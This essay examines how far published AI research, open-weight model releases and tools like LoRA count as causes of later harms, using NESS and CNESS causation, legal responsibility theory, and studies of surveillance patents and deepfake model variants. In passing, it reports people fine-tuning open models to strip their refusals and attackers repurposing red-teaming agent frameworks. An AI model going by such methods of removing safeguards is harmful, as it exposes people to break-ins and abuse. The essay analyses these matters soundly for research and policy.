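# Published research and released AI models as remote contributions to later harm

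## Papers, model weights and tools as inputs to other people's systems

A new AI system usually combines training techniques from published papers, software that other people wrote and, often, a model that another organisation trained and put online. Most of this reuse is beneficial or has little effect. Some of it leads to harm, which may occur years after the original work and several steps removed from it. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how far back along such a chain causation extends, and how far back responsibility does.

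In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes a cheaper way to train models. Three years later, strangers use the method to train a model, other strangers alter that model, and someone uses the altered version to hurt people. The researcher regrets this but says that it would have happened anyway, because another group was about to publish the same idea, and that someone else chose to do the damage. This reply is probably right about some of the facts, but it combines separate claims. If another group really was about to publish, perhaps the harm did not depend on this particular paper. The paper may still have contributed to the harm that occurred, and whether the researcher acted well is a separate question.

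Here, an *early work* is a paper, technique, set of model weights or software tool that others later build on. Its contribution to a harm is *remote* when it leads to the harm only through later steps, usually by other people.

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so linking a paper to one means claiming that the paper would have been part of it if it had come about by a certain route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates risks that already produce documented harm from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. The evidence on remote contributions comes from documented harms, specifically sexual deepfakes and computer break-ins. These cases are good evidence of how techniques, weights and tools pass from one person to another, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, which might require money, expertise or coordination that faking a photograph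 does not.

### What each kind of early work hands on

An architecture or training technique is an idea, and anyone who wants to use it has to implement it, find data and pay for computing. Diffusion, for example, is the technique behind most current image generators. During training, a diffusion model adds noise to pictures and learns to reverse the process, so that it can later start from noise and produce a picture that fits a written prompt. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) lists the products that followed from it: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in 2022, then Midjourney, Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion, all from competing developers. A reader cannot generate images with a diffusion paper alone, but rival companies with engineers and hardware can each build a product from it. It does not matter much whether the technique first appeared in an open project, because developers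 of open and closed models often adopt each other's techniques, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes.

Releasing a model's weights gives other people a finished capability. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who downloads one gets the result of that spending for almost nothing. Unlike a paper, which describes how to make something, the download supplies the working model, usually without the training code or data. The recipient can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing, whether to serve a neglected language or to remove its refusals. The original developer can't recall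 the weights and no longer controls access to the model. Hosting platforms and later deployers are left to check who the customers are and monitor what they do, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

Tools lower the cost of a task and the skill it requires. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is both a published technique and a tool, since most people now get it as ready-made software. A model stores its weights in large matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains only a correction to it, so that the adapted model computes with W + PQ, where P and Q are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. If P has 16 columns and Q has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 entries together, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. Hawkins and colleagues found that with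 LoRA a person can build a deepfake generator for a chosen individual from as few as 20 images, in around 15 minutes, on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Hacking software has been reused in the same way. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026. Attackers had taken up agent frameworks originally designed for red teaming (mock attacks that test an organisation's own defences) and were running them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency believed that these tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but add speed, scale and persistence, and cut costs. The tools can still lead to more attacks, because many people never carry out an attack that is possible but slow and expensive.

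### Technique T, two laboratories, a variant and an attacker

In a simplified example, an author publishes a training technique, T. Laboratories A and B separately use T to train their own models, and both release the weights. A third party downloads A's model, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to help with computer break-ins, and uploads this variant. An attacker finds the variant and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

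Both the author and Laboratory A can say that the attack would have happened anyway, but they would have to support the claim differently. Laboratory A can point to B's existing model, which the third party could have downloaded that same afternoon. B also used T, so the author has to argue that someone else would have invented T or that the laboratories would have managed with another method, which may well be true but is a claim about work that nobody did.

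Stability AI released the Stable Diffusion family of open image models, and Black Forest Labs released the Flux family. Other people fine-tuned these models, mostly with LoRA, and uploaded the variants to the hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants for producing images of identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96 per cent targeted women. The researchers worked from names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images. Their figures therefore count variants and downloads, not victims, and one download might lead to no images or to thousands. The totals also leave out anything people share privately.

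Third parties like the one in the example also exist for text models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They add that open models tend to pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to work out who should be accountable.

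Computer ethicists called this difficulty the problem of many hands well before open-weight models existed. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives the standard example, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Still, everyone involved was dealing with the same machine and could, at least in principle, have talked to the others, whereas whoever wrote T may never learn that the variant exists.

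### Ordinary cases for the causal terms

A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened. A visitor leaves the garden gate open and the dog gets out; had the visitor shut the gate, the dog would still be in the garden. The but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law, according to Michael Moore's current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*. Part of its appeal is that it captures whether the person made a difference, which people care about.

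The but-for test gives odd results when the conditions present are more than enough to produce the harm. Tony Honoré, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, describes two contractors who each, independently, fail to deliver essential building supplies on time. The project would still have been late if only one of them had failed, so by the but-for test neither contractor caused the delay. The usual fix is to look for a *sufficient set*, a group of actual conditions that together are enough to produce the harm. The first contractor's failure forms one such set with the builders' need for those supplies and the lack of any in storage. The second contractor's failure forms another with the same background conditions. Each failure is then a *NESS cause*, a necessary element of a sufficient set, because the rest of its set would not have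 been enough without it.

Being one of the causes of an outcome does not always count for much, however. Suppose four people are pushing a stalled car, and a fifth joins in once it is already rolling downhill by itself. The fifth person really does push, but the push is *superfluous*. A push from someone who joined while it was still unclear whether the car would move is not superfluous, even if it later turns out that three people would have been enough. The distinction comes from Julia Nefsky's work on problems such as climate change and voting, where no single act seems to change the result. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, she argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, though not every causal contribution helps. On this approach, an act is *non-superfluous* if the person does it while the outcome is still open and could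 depend on whether enough acts of that kind are done. Her cases involve many people doing much the same thing. One more open-weight release among dozens resembles those cases, but a single paper introducing a new technique resembles them less, and the idea may need adapting to cover it.

A *substitute* is another work that filled, or would have filled, the same role as the early work. If the taxi had not come, the passenger would have caught the bus and reached the airport at the same hour. Substitutes matter a great deal in policy because open releases are often assessed by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is close to a but-for test for releases. Laboratory A's model could add very little risk, given B's, even though the third party made the variant from A's model, just as the taxi took the passenger to the airport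 even though the bus would have done the same.

Finally, an *intervening agent* is a person whose own free choice lies between the early work and the harm. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour decides to burgle a house with it, the neighbour is an intervening agent. There are several such agents in the chain from T. The laboratories meant no harm, the attacker chose to cause it, and the third party falls somewhere in between, depending on what they expected people to do with the variant.

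### Contributing, having to answer, and being to blame

Whether T contributed to the attack on the hospital is a question about what happened. Answering it does not determine whether T's author is responsible for the attack or whether the author is to blame, and answering either of those questions does not settle the other two.

Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) describes two cases. In one, a child charges down a hallway and knocks a guest into a valuable vase. The guest's fall helps break the vase, but the guest is not to blame. In the other, a driver runs into a parked car and tells the owner. The owner should not condemn the driver immediately but can fairly demand an explanation. Swerving to avoid a small boy would justify the damage, and a steering failure in a car the driver had carefully maintained would excuse it. The driver is to blame if they swerved for a snail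 or never had the steering checked. Duff calls having to explain "answerability" and being open to blame when the explanation is inadequate "liability". He holds that in ordinary moral life people have to answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident.

Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, draws the line in much the same place. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger is not to blame, but owes an apology and help getting up. Other philosophers use "responsible" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they are morally responsible for it. In Honoré's wider sense, the same person does have to answer for the explosion, and has a very good answer to give. The wider sense suits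 authors of early work better, because an author can owe people an account, or some help in repairing the damage, without having done anything wrong.

Contributing to a harm does not by itself mean having to answer for it. Duff's driver hit the car directly. In the older encyclopedia entry on causation, Honoré imagines a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child then conceived grows up and commits a murder. The murderer would not have existed without the doctor's failure, but no one would hold the doctor responsible for the killing. T's author is somewhere between the driver and the doctor, and much of the dispute is about where.

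Blame requires still more. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the usual two conditions for "moral responsibility" in the narrower sense: the action must cause the outcome, and the agent must have been aware in some form of its possible moral consequences. Most accounts also require that the agent acted freely. A researcher who chose to publish will normally meet that condition, so the argument tends to be about causation and what the researcher knew or should have known.

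The author's reply that the harm would have happened anyway does not show that T made no contribution, since either of the late contractors could say the same. The reply works better as part of a justification. If the author had good reason to think that publishing would add little danger and do real good, then publishing may have been the right choice, and the author can admit the contribution and still reject the blame. But that defence depends on what the author could reasonably have believed on the day of publication, so the discovery of a rival group two years later does not support it.

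## How an early work can be part of what suffices for a later harm

The NESS test comes from tort law, the branch of law that covers who has to pay for an injury. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basic idea in 1959, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright revived and named it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). As in the case of the two late contractors, a condition can pass the test by being necessary to one sufficient set, even if the outcome did not depend on that condition.

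Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, apply the test to two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either would have been enough, and count both as causes. If one fire instead burns the house down before the other arrives, only the first is a cause. Wright and Puppe call this preemption. They insist that a sufficient set must be complete, with every condition for the process in place up to the outcome itself, and the second fire had no house left to burn. Similarly, suppose a woman drinks a lethal poison that has no antidote, and someone beheads her before it takes effect. The poison made it certain that she would die within hours, but it did not contribute to her death. A rival paper could likewise make it certain that somebody will soon train a cheap model, yet play no part in any model that anyone trains.

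Most models draw on many papers, and the NESS test also covers these cases. Suppose a laboratory can afford a training run only if it saves two million dollars, and it uses three published techniques that save one million each. No single technique was necessary, because the other two would have been enough, and none was enough alone. But any two form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so all three are NESS causes. Wright and Puppe reach the same conclusion about three votes for a motion that needed only two.

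Wright and Puppe disagree when the contributions are unequal. Suppose one technique saves two million dollars and another saves one million, and the larger saving was enough without the smaller. Wright still counts the smaller one as a cause. The larger technique can truthfully be described as saving "at least one million", and under that description it needs the smaller one to make up a sufficient set. Puppe does not allow this redescription when one condition was already enough by itself. Wright argues that which source supplied which part of the total cannot affect what happens. That seems right for money or heat, but it means that almost any technique a laboratory actually used and benefited from contributed something. Wright accepts this and relies on the rules on legal responsibility to excuse trivial contributors.

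A more basic difficulty is what "sufficient" means. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test looks formal but leaves this crucial word undefined. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give the example of a flagpole. Given the laws of optics and the angle of the sun, the length of the pole's shadow is sufficient to fix the pole's height but does not cause it. Wright answers that he means causal sufficiency, which runs only from causes to effects. Fumerton and Kress reply that explaining causation in terms of causal sufficiency risks circularity.

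Fumerton and Kress also show how an irrelevant fact can get into a sufficient set. A man is wearing a blue shirt when a fire breaks out in his basement. The compound condition "either he is not wearing a blue shirt, or everything that led to the fire happened" is true, but it is not sufficient for the fire by itself. Combined with the fact that he is wearing a blue shirt, it implies that everything that led to the fire happened, so the shirt becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. To prevent this, they suggest excluding compound conditions that have a sufficient condition hidden inside them.

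### The hospital attack in equations

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, avoids much of this trouble by writing down the causal laws first. He uses a causal model, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. Each equation has the effect on the left and whatever acts on it on the right, so the height of a flagpole can appear in the equation for its shadow but not the other way round. The blue shirt appears in no equation for the fire. The circularity that worried Fumerton and Kress remains a problem for anyone who hopes to define causation from scratch, because whoever writes the equations must already know what acts on what. It matters less here, since nobody disputes that laboratories train models with published techniques, though what that implies about one paper is still an open question.

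*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) gives six exact definitions of "sufficient" and combines them with two readings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of causation. The 2020 version stays close to Wright's own wording.

In the example of the hospital, let each letter have the value 1 if the thing it stands for happened and 0 if it did not. T is the publication of the technique. D1 and D2 are the data and computing power of Laboratories A and B, and W1 and W2 are the models they released. H is the harm to the hospital. A is the attacker's act (the letter has nothing to do with Laboratory A), and for brevity it includes the third party's fine-tuning. Then:

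W1 = T and D1

W2 = T and D2

H = (W1 or W2) and A

Everything on the right-hand side of the equations happened, so every letter has the value 1. The attacker's act appears in the equations as one more condition, like fuel for a fire, but this doesn't settle whether a free choice deserves special treatment.

For Beckers, a set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables in the model take. (Background facts outside the model, such as a working electricity grid, stay fixed. D1, D2 and A therefore have to be variables in the model, or T would look sufficient all by itself.) A condition C is a *direct NESS cause* of an outcome E if there is some set S of other conditions such that:

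1. C and everything in S actually occurred.
2. C and S together are sufficient for E.
3. S without C is not sufficient for E.

The technique (T) is a direct NESS cause of the model (W1). The set S contains only computing (D1), which guarantees the model when combined with the technique but not without it. Likewise, W1 is a direct NESS cause of the harm (H), with A as the other member of the sufficient set.

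But T is not a direct NESS cause of H. T and A together do not guarantee the harm, since W1 and W2 might both be 0. Adding W1 makes the set sufficient, but then T is redundant, because W1 and A are enough without it. If only direct causes counted as causes, no published paper could help to cause anything that happened on a hospital's computers, because the finished model would always come between the paper and the event.

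Beckers, following Wright, therefore counts C as a *NESS cause* of E if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C to E. T directly causes W1, and W1 directly causes the harm H, so T is a NESS cause of H.

Ordinary cases need chaining as well as remote ones. In his article on moral responsibility, Beckers considers an assassin who fires at a victim, in a model with one variable for the shot and another for the bullet's hitting its target. The hit alone is sufficient for the death, so the shot is not a direct NESS cause and counts only through the chain. The same would be true of any act if the model included the steps after it in enough detail. Chaining also continues back past T to T's own sources, and that regress needs separate treatment.

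If T is 0 in these equations, neither model exists and the attack does not happen. If only W1 is 0, Laboratory B's model still exists and the attack goes ahead. Likewise, if only W2 is 0, Laboratory A's model is enough. The harm therefore depends on the paper but on neither model alone. A remote input that several routes share can be necessary for a harm even when no single input right before the harm is.

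Others besides the author also contributed. Beckers discusses a case that Rosenberg and Glymour raised against computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of causation. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would be enough to kill. Nobody would have fired without the leader, but the victim would still have died if any one of the others had not fired. Halpern's definition makes the leader the only cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". Under the NESS test, everyone who fired is a cause, and so are both laboratories in the equations above. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treats the legal responsibility of such causes as a separate question.

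### Works that people used and works that were merely available

Now add a substitute. T* is a different technique, also public, that would have served both laboratories just as well:

W1 = (T or T*) and D1

W2 = (T or T*) and D2

If T is set to 0, the models don't change, because T* is still there. T is therefore no longer a but-for cause of the attack. It is still a NESS cause, since T and D1 together guarantee W1 and D1 alone does not, whether or not T* exists. So an early work can be part of what brought about a harm that would have happened without it. Whether such a contribution also counts as helping, in Nefsky's sense, depends on further conditions.

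These equations count too many things as causes because they include what was available but not what people did with it. T* and D1 also guarantee W1, so T* counts as a NESS cause even if both laboratories trained with T and nobody at either one opened the other paper. Laboratory B's model also counts as a cause of the attack, though the third party downloaded only Laboratory A's.

Beckers shows the remedy with a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. A model with variables only for the two throws cannot tell them apart. With further variables for whose rock hits, and an equation by which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. The same can be done for papers. Let U1 mean that Laboratory A trains its model with T, and V1 that it trains its model with T*, which it would do only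 if it were not using T:

U1 = T

V1 = T* and not U1

W1 = (U1 or V1) and D1

With both papers public, U1 is 1 and V1 is 0. A chain of direct NESS causes now leads from T through U1 and W1 to the harm. No such chain starts at T*, because T* is not a necessary element of a sufficient set for anything that occurred. If similar variables are added for the third party's choice of model, Laboratory A's release is a NESS cause and Laboratory B's is not. Laboratory A's release is still not a but-for cause, because the third party would have used Laboratory B's model instead.

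The attack would not have happened without at least one of the two models, so as a group they are a but-for cause. Wright and Puppe reject using such a group to count each member as a cause, because this method cannot distinguish a condition that contributed to the harm from one that only could have. It would count Laboratory B's model as a cause even if the model had sat unused on a server.

It isn't always clear what counts as "using" a paper. Wright and Puppe hold that a piece of information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of the decision. By that standard, a T* paper that the engineers read and dismissed did not contribute to their decision to go ahead. If it helped persuade them that cheap training was possible, it did contribute, even if they never implemented its method.

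People can also use a work without making it part of the harm. In an example that Beckers takes from Halpern and Judea Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires it, and a third person shoots a prisoner with a different gun. Loading the first gun was not a cause of the death. Likewise, one attacker might download a model, remove its refusals and then lose interest, while another brings down the hospital with unrelated software. The model's release did not contribute to the attack on the hospital.

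### Where chaining goes wrong

Chaining has a flaw, which Beckers exposes with two short equations:

D = C

E = D or not C

For example, let C be a researcher's disclosure of a security flaw, D the developer's patch and E the system's safety from attacks that exploit the flaw. Assume that the developer always patches in time once the flaw is public, and that no attacker would have found it without the disclosure. The researcher discloses the flaw, the developer patches it and the system is safe. Disclosure is a direct NESS cause of the patch, and the patch is a direct NESS cause of the safety, so disclosure is a NESS cause of the safety. But the system would have been just as safe if the researcher had kept quiet, because the disclosure created the danger that the patch removed.

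The disclosure can't be rejected just because it made no difference to whether the system was safe, since given T*, T also made no difference to whether the attack happened. Beckers needs a condition that excludes the disclosure without also excluding every early work that has a substitute.

His solution is the *Counterfactual NESS* definition, or CNESS, which considers the path by which a cause works. A path is the list of variables in the chain between the cause and the effect. C is a CNESS cause of E if C is a NESS cause of E along some path, and its alternative would not have been a NESS cause of E along that path or any path made up only of variables from it. A direct cause has an empty path, which counts as part of every other path.

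Disclosure leads to safety through the patch, D. Keeping quiet would also have led to safety, but with no intermediate step. A path with no intermediate steps counts as part of any path, including the one through D, so disclosure fails the test.

Beckers also applies the definition to a case from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots and kills the victim. If the trainee had lost his nerve, his supervisor, standing by, would have fired instead. The trainee's shot leads directly to the death. His failure to shoot would also have led to the death, but only through the supervisor's shot, which is not on the path from the trainee's shot to the death. So the trainee's shot is a CNESS cause, as almost everyone thinks it should be. T is a CNESS cause of the attack for the same reason. It leads to the attack through U1 and W1, whereas without T the attack would have needed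 V1, the use of the substitute.

Under the definition, an author who decides not to publish is also not a cause of the harm that a rival's paper makes possible. Suppose the author withholds T, a rival publishes T* because no one else has published the work, and the attack follows from T*. Under the plain NESS test, withholding T caused the rival's publication, which caused the models, which caused the harm, so the author is a cause of the attack whether or not T is published. Beckers calls the parallel result absurd in the case of an assassin who doesn't shoot. CNESS avoids this result because publishing T would have led to the attack by a shorter version of the same path, without the rival.

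The weak point of CNESS is that its verdicts can change with the choice of variables. In the disclosure example, we can add a variable B for "the flaw stays secret", with B = not C and E = D or B. Keeping quiet then leads to safety through B rather than through the patch, so disclosure becomes a CNESS cause of the safety even though the story is the same. The new equations have the same form as a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. According to *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026), most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival, but they disagree widely about which equations describe the case.

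An author could exploit this in two ways. First, the author could treat the substitute as a fixed background fact, so that the absence of T alone is enough to give the laboratories a cheap method, and write W1 = (U1 or not T) and D1. T then fails the CNESS test, as the disclosure did. Second, the author could say that T was only a switch, since the laboratories were going to train cheap models anyway and the paper diverted them from one method to another.

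Both have fair answers, though neither is a proof. A sensible rule is to give a separate variable to anything that could have turned out differently on its own. The rival might have failed or published something that did not work, so T* belongs in the model. Under the assumption that nobody else could find the flaw, "the flaw stays secret" was only another name for the researcher's silence and needed no separate variable. If attackers might have found the flaw, secrecy does need its own variable, and disclosure counts as a cause of the safety. That seems right, because the patch then protects against something that could really have happened. The switch does differ from T, since the engineer adds nothing to the train's motion, whereas T supplies the method the laboratories used for training. Equations with a variable for each route do not capture this difference.

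Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have recently distinguished backups from switches by asking whether the backup violates a norm. Beckers replies with the case of a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while her supervisor stands by, ready to operate if she falters. The supervisor's readiness violates no norm, so Andreas and Günther's recent definitions imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival. The results would be just as strange for papers, since T would count as contributing to the attack if the rival's plan to publish was reckless but not if it was respectable.

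Beckers concludes that verdicts are poor evidence for any definition when their own defenders keep revising them. His own definition has also changed. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) defines a cause through dependence in a structurally simplified version of the model. CNESS is therefore one serious candidate among several. Enno Fischer argues in a 2024 article listed on PhilArchive that definitions based on models are workable in law only if someone can supply a suitable model of the case. For early works, supplying one depends largely on finding out who used what.

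### The paper, the technique or the idea

So far T has stood for both a technique and its publication. The difference matters when two people publish the same technique. Suppose the author and a rival independently published T, and both laboratories learned it from the author's paper. The different technique T* was also available, but nobody used it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, the standard view is that causes and effects are events. Publishing the paper is an event. The technique T is not, although several different events could have brought about the fact that somebody made T public. Wright and Puppe hold that the causes are particular features of events, so one has to specify which feature one means.

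| The supposed part | But-for cause of the attack? | NESS cause of the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The author's paper | No, because the laboratories could have learned T from the rival | Yes |
| The rival's paper | No | No, because nobody worked from it |
| Technique T, whoever published it | No, because T* would have served | Yes |
| Some sufficiently cheap way to train | Yes | Yes |

Without T*, the third row would change, and technique T would be a but-for cause even though neither paper was. People who argue about whether "the research" was necessary for a harm can easily misunderstand each other if one means a paper whose technique also appeared in another paper and the other means the technique itself, which had no substitute.

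The more broadly a contribution is described, the more necessary it becomes to the later harm and the less it has to do with any particular author. The harm may have required some sufficiently cheap way to train a model, but an author publishes a particular paper, so that paper is the right thing to examine when judging what the author contributed. Broader descriptions are useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a whole line of research should go ahead.

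Even the parts of a single paper may need to be assessed separately. Wright and Puppe say that in law, the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct must have caused the injury. Suppose it was reasonable to publish the idea behind T but careless to attach code that anyone could run without expertise. If both laboratories read the paper and wrote their own software, the paper contributed to the attack but the attached code did not. If Laboratory A could build its model only by running the attached code, the code contributed too.

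The harm must be described with the same care. Laboratory A's model was not a but-for cause of the attack, but describing the harm as "an attack with a variant of Laboratory A's model" makes it look like one. Wright and Puppe object that this method could make anything look like a but-for cause. If a death is described as the death of a man in a hat, for example, the hat becomes necessary for it. The harm to the hospital was that its computers stopped working, so the description of the harm should not include which model the attacker used.

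## Evidence that traces papers and models to later uses

In the equations for the hospital attack, the paper's contribution depended on U1, which represents whether Laboratory A trained its model with T or with something else. In a real case, someone has to find that out, usually from records that other people kept for other purposes. Inventors cite papers in their patents, uploaders name the models they started from, and investigators examine the software that attackers ran. These records cover different steps between an early work and a harm, and none of the main studies traces a single paper all the way to an injured person.

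### From papers to patents

The largest study of papers deals with computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite the conference's papers. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

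To find out what the technology was for, a team of six read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, choosing ten pairs at random from each year. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data it dealt with. Half of the documents were coded by more than one person, and the coders discussed any disagreement until they settled it.

| Most specific data the document deals with | Papers | Patents |
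|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extract data about humans. The row for places is the most debatable. For example, it includes a paper about splitting a scene into objects, whose example picture happens to show an office. Without that row, the figures fall to 72 and 70 per cent, still large majorities. But extracting data about humans is a much wider category than surveillance in the everyday sense. A car has to detect pedestrians to brake for them. One of the sampled patents also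 describes a system that detects pedestrians, and it lists automated patrol of the US-Mexico border among the system's uses.

The 23,000 patents were too many to read this closely, so Kalluri and colleagues searched the full collection for keywords. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of 57 words and phrases. The list includes "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". The team tested each word by looking at ten random patents that contained it, and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store". Ten is a small sample, so even if a word meant something else in a quarter of the patents containing it, there would be a better than one in twenty chance that none of those patents appeared in the sample.

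By this measure, the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The comparison uses eight years from each decade and leaves out 2018 and 2019, because a patent typically appears three or four years after the paper it cites. Patents of any kind cited 664 of the 1990s papers, and surveillance patents cited half of those. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79 per cent. Most of the rise therefore comes from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which increased by a factor of 3.5, while the share cited by surveillance patents increased by a factor of about 1.6.

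Even the increase in that share is hard to interpret, because a paper counts if just one patent citing it is a surveillance patent. Overall, a little under half of the patents contained a listed word. If each patent had an even chance of containing one, independently of the others, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50 per cent chance of counting, a paper cited by two would have a 75 per cent chance, and a paper cited by three almost 88 per cent. So if papers in the 2010s were each cited by more patents, the share would have risen even if the patents were no more likely to contain a listed word.

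The same problem affects what Kalluri and colleagues call a field-wide norm. They looked at institutions, countries and subfields with at least ten papers that patents cite. Surveillance patents cited most of those papers for 74 per cent of the institutions, 83 per cent of the countries and 69 per cent of the subfields. This is good evidence that the surveillance industry draws on more than a few rogue laboratories. But the calculation ignores every paper that no patent cites, so it does not show that most of an institution's research ends up in surveillance patents.

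Still, the word list is probably not too generous overall. It matched a little under half of the patents, whereas people who read a sample of patents found human data in 86 per cent of them. The two groups of patents are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the search missed more patents dealing with human data than it wrongly included. A possible explanation, from Kalluri and colleagues, is that many documents refer to people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure has labels such as "person sitting" in tiny print. The papers' titles provide separate evidence of a change in the field, because they don't depend on the list. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s.

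Kalluri and colleagues checked the database that supplied the links between patents and papers, and found that over 99 per cent of its links were correct and that it included 78 per cent of the real ones. But a correct link does not prove that the invention used the paper, because inventors cite papers for different reasons. Some build on the paper, while others cite it only to show how their invention differs, in which case the paper was available but not used.

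A patent is not a harm either, since the company may never build the device or may sell it for harmless uses such as sorting holiday photographs. In an earlier study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined visual surveillance research more narrowly, as work on algorithms such as facial recognition that could be used to watch individuals or groups. CSET noted that even these algorithms have many benign, commercial applications.

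Publicity for the *Nature* paper did not always distinguish between these steps. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the paper's authors works, named Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top institutions "producing the most surveillance", although they had produced papers. Nature Asia's press release (2025) quotes a commentary by Jathan Sadowski, who sees "an intimate relationship" between academic research and its surveillance applications by the military, police and corporations. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) states more cautiously that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies". Patents are good evidence of what companies wanted to protect, and therefore that surveillance technology draws on computer vision research as a whole, but weak evidence that a particular paper contributed to the monitoring of a particular person.

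### From base models to variants

Model weights provide better evidence of later use than papers do. A fully fine-tuned variant starts from its parent model's weights. A LoRA file contains only changes to the parent's weights, so a LoRA for Flux works only with Flux or a close relative of it.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined which base models people had used to build deepfake variants. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They removed the developers' own releases, compressed copies of them, and models with fewer than 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or fewer than 250 in total on Civitai. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. This left 15,349 variants, which they labelled by hand. Of the 4,358 Flux variants, 1,271 (29 per cent) were for making deepfakes, compared with 810 of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants (7.3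 per cent).

These percentages vary widely between the two sites. On Civitai, 35 per cent of the Flux variants were for deepfakes, compared with 14.5 per cent on Hugging Face. For Stable Diffusion, the figures were 11 per cent and about 0.3 per cent. The sample also contains only variants whose names include the base model, so a file named only after an actress would be left out. The share of all Flux variants made for deepfakes could therefore be higher or lower than 29 per cent.

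"Deepfake" here means a realistic image of any identifiable person, sexual or not. About an eighth of the deepfake variants in the sample also counted as sexual based on names alone, mostly because they depicted adult-film performers. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders disguise the purpose of many others to stay within the sites' rules.

The targets were almost all women, and many were well known. Of the 100 most downloaded variants that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity", most depicted people who worked in film, television or music. Others were much less famous. More than 1,000 variants with that tag also had tags referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. One account made 975 of them, while about half of the accounts made just one.

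These records also trace a published technique. Uploaders tagged 80 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants as LoRAs, so more than 27,000 of them used LoRA, a method from a 2021 paper. This is firmer evidence of use than a patent citation, because making a LoRA requires the method, while a patent can cite a method without using it. The tags don't show whether uploaders used the paper itself. Online tutorials explain the whole process, and many uploaders have probably never seen the original article.

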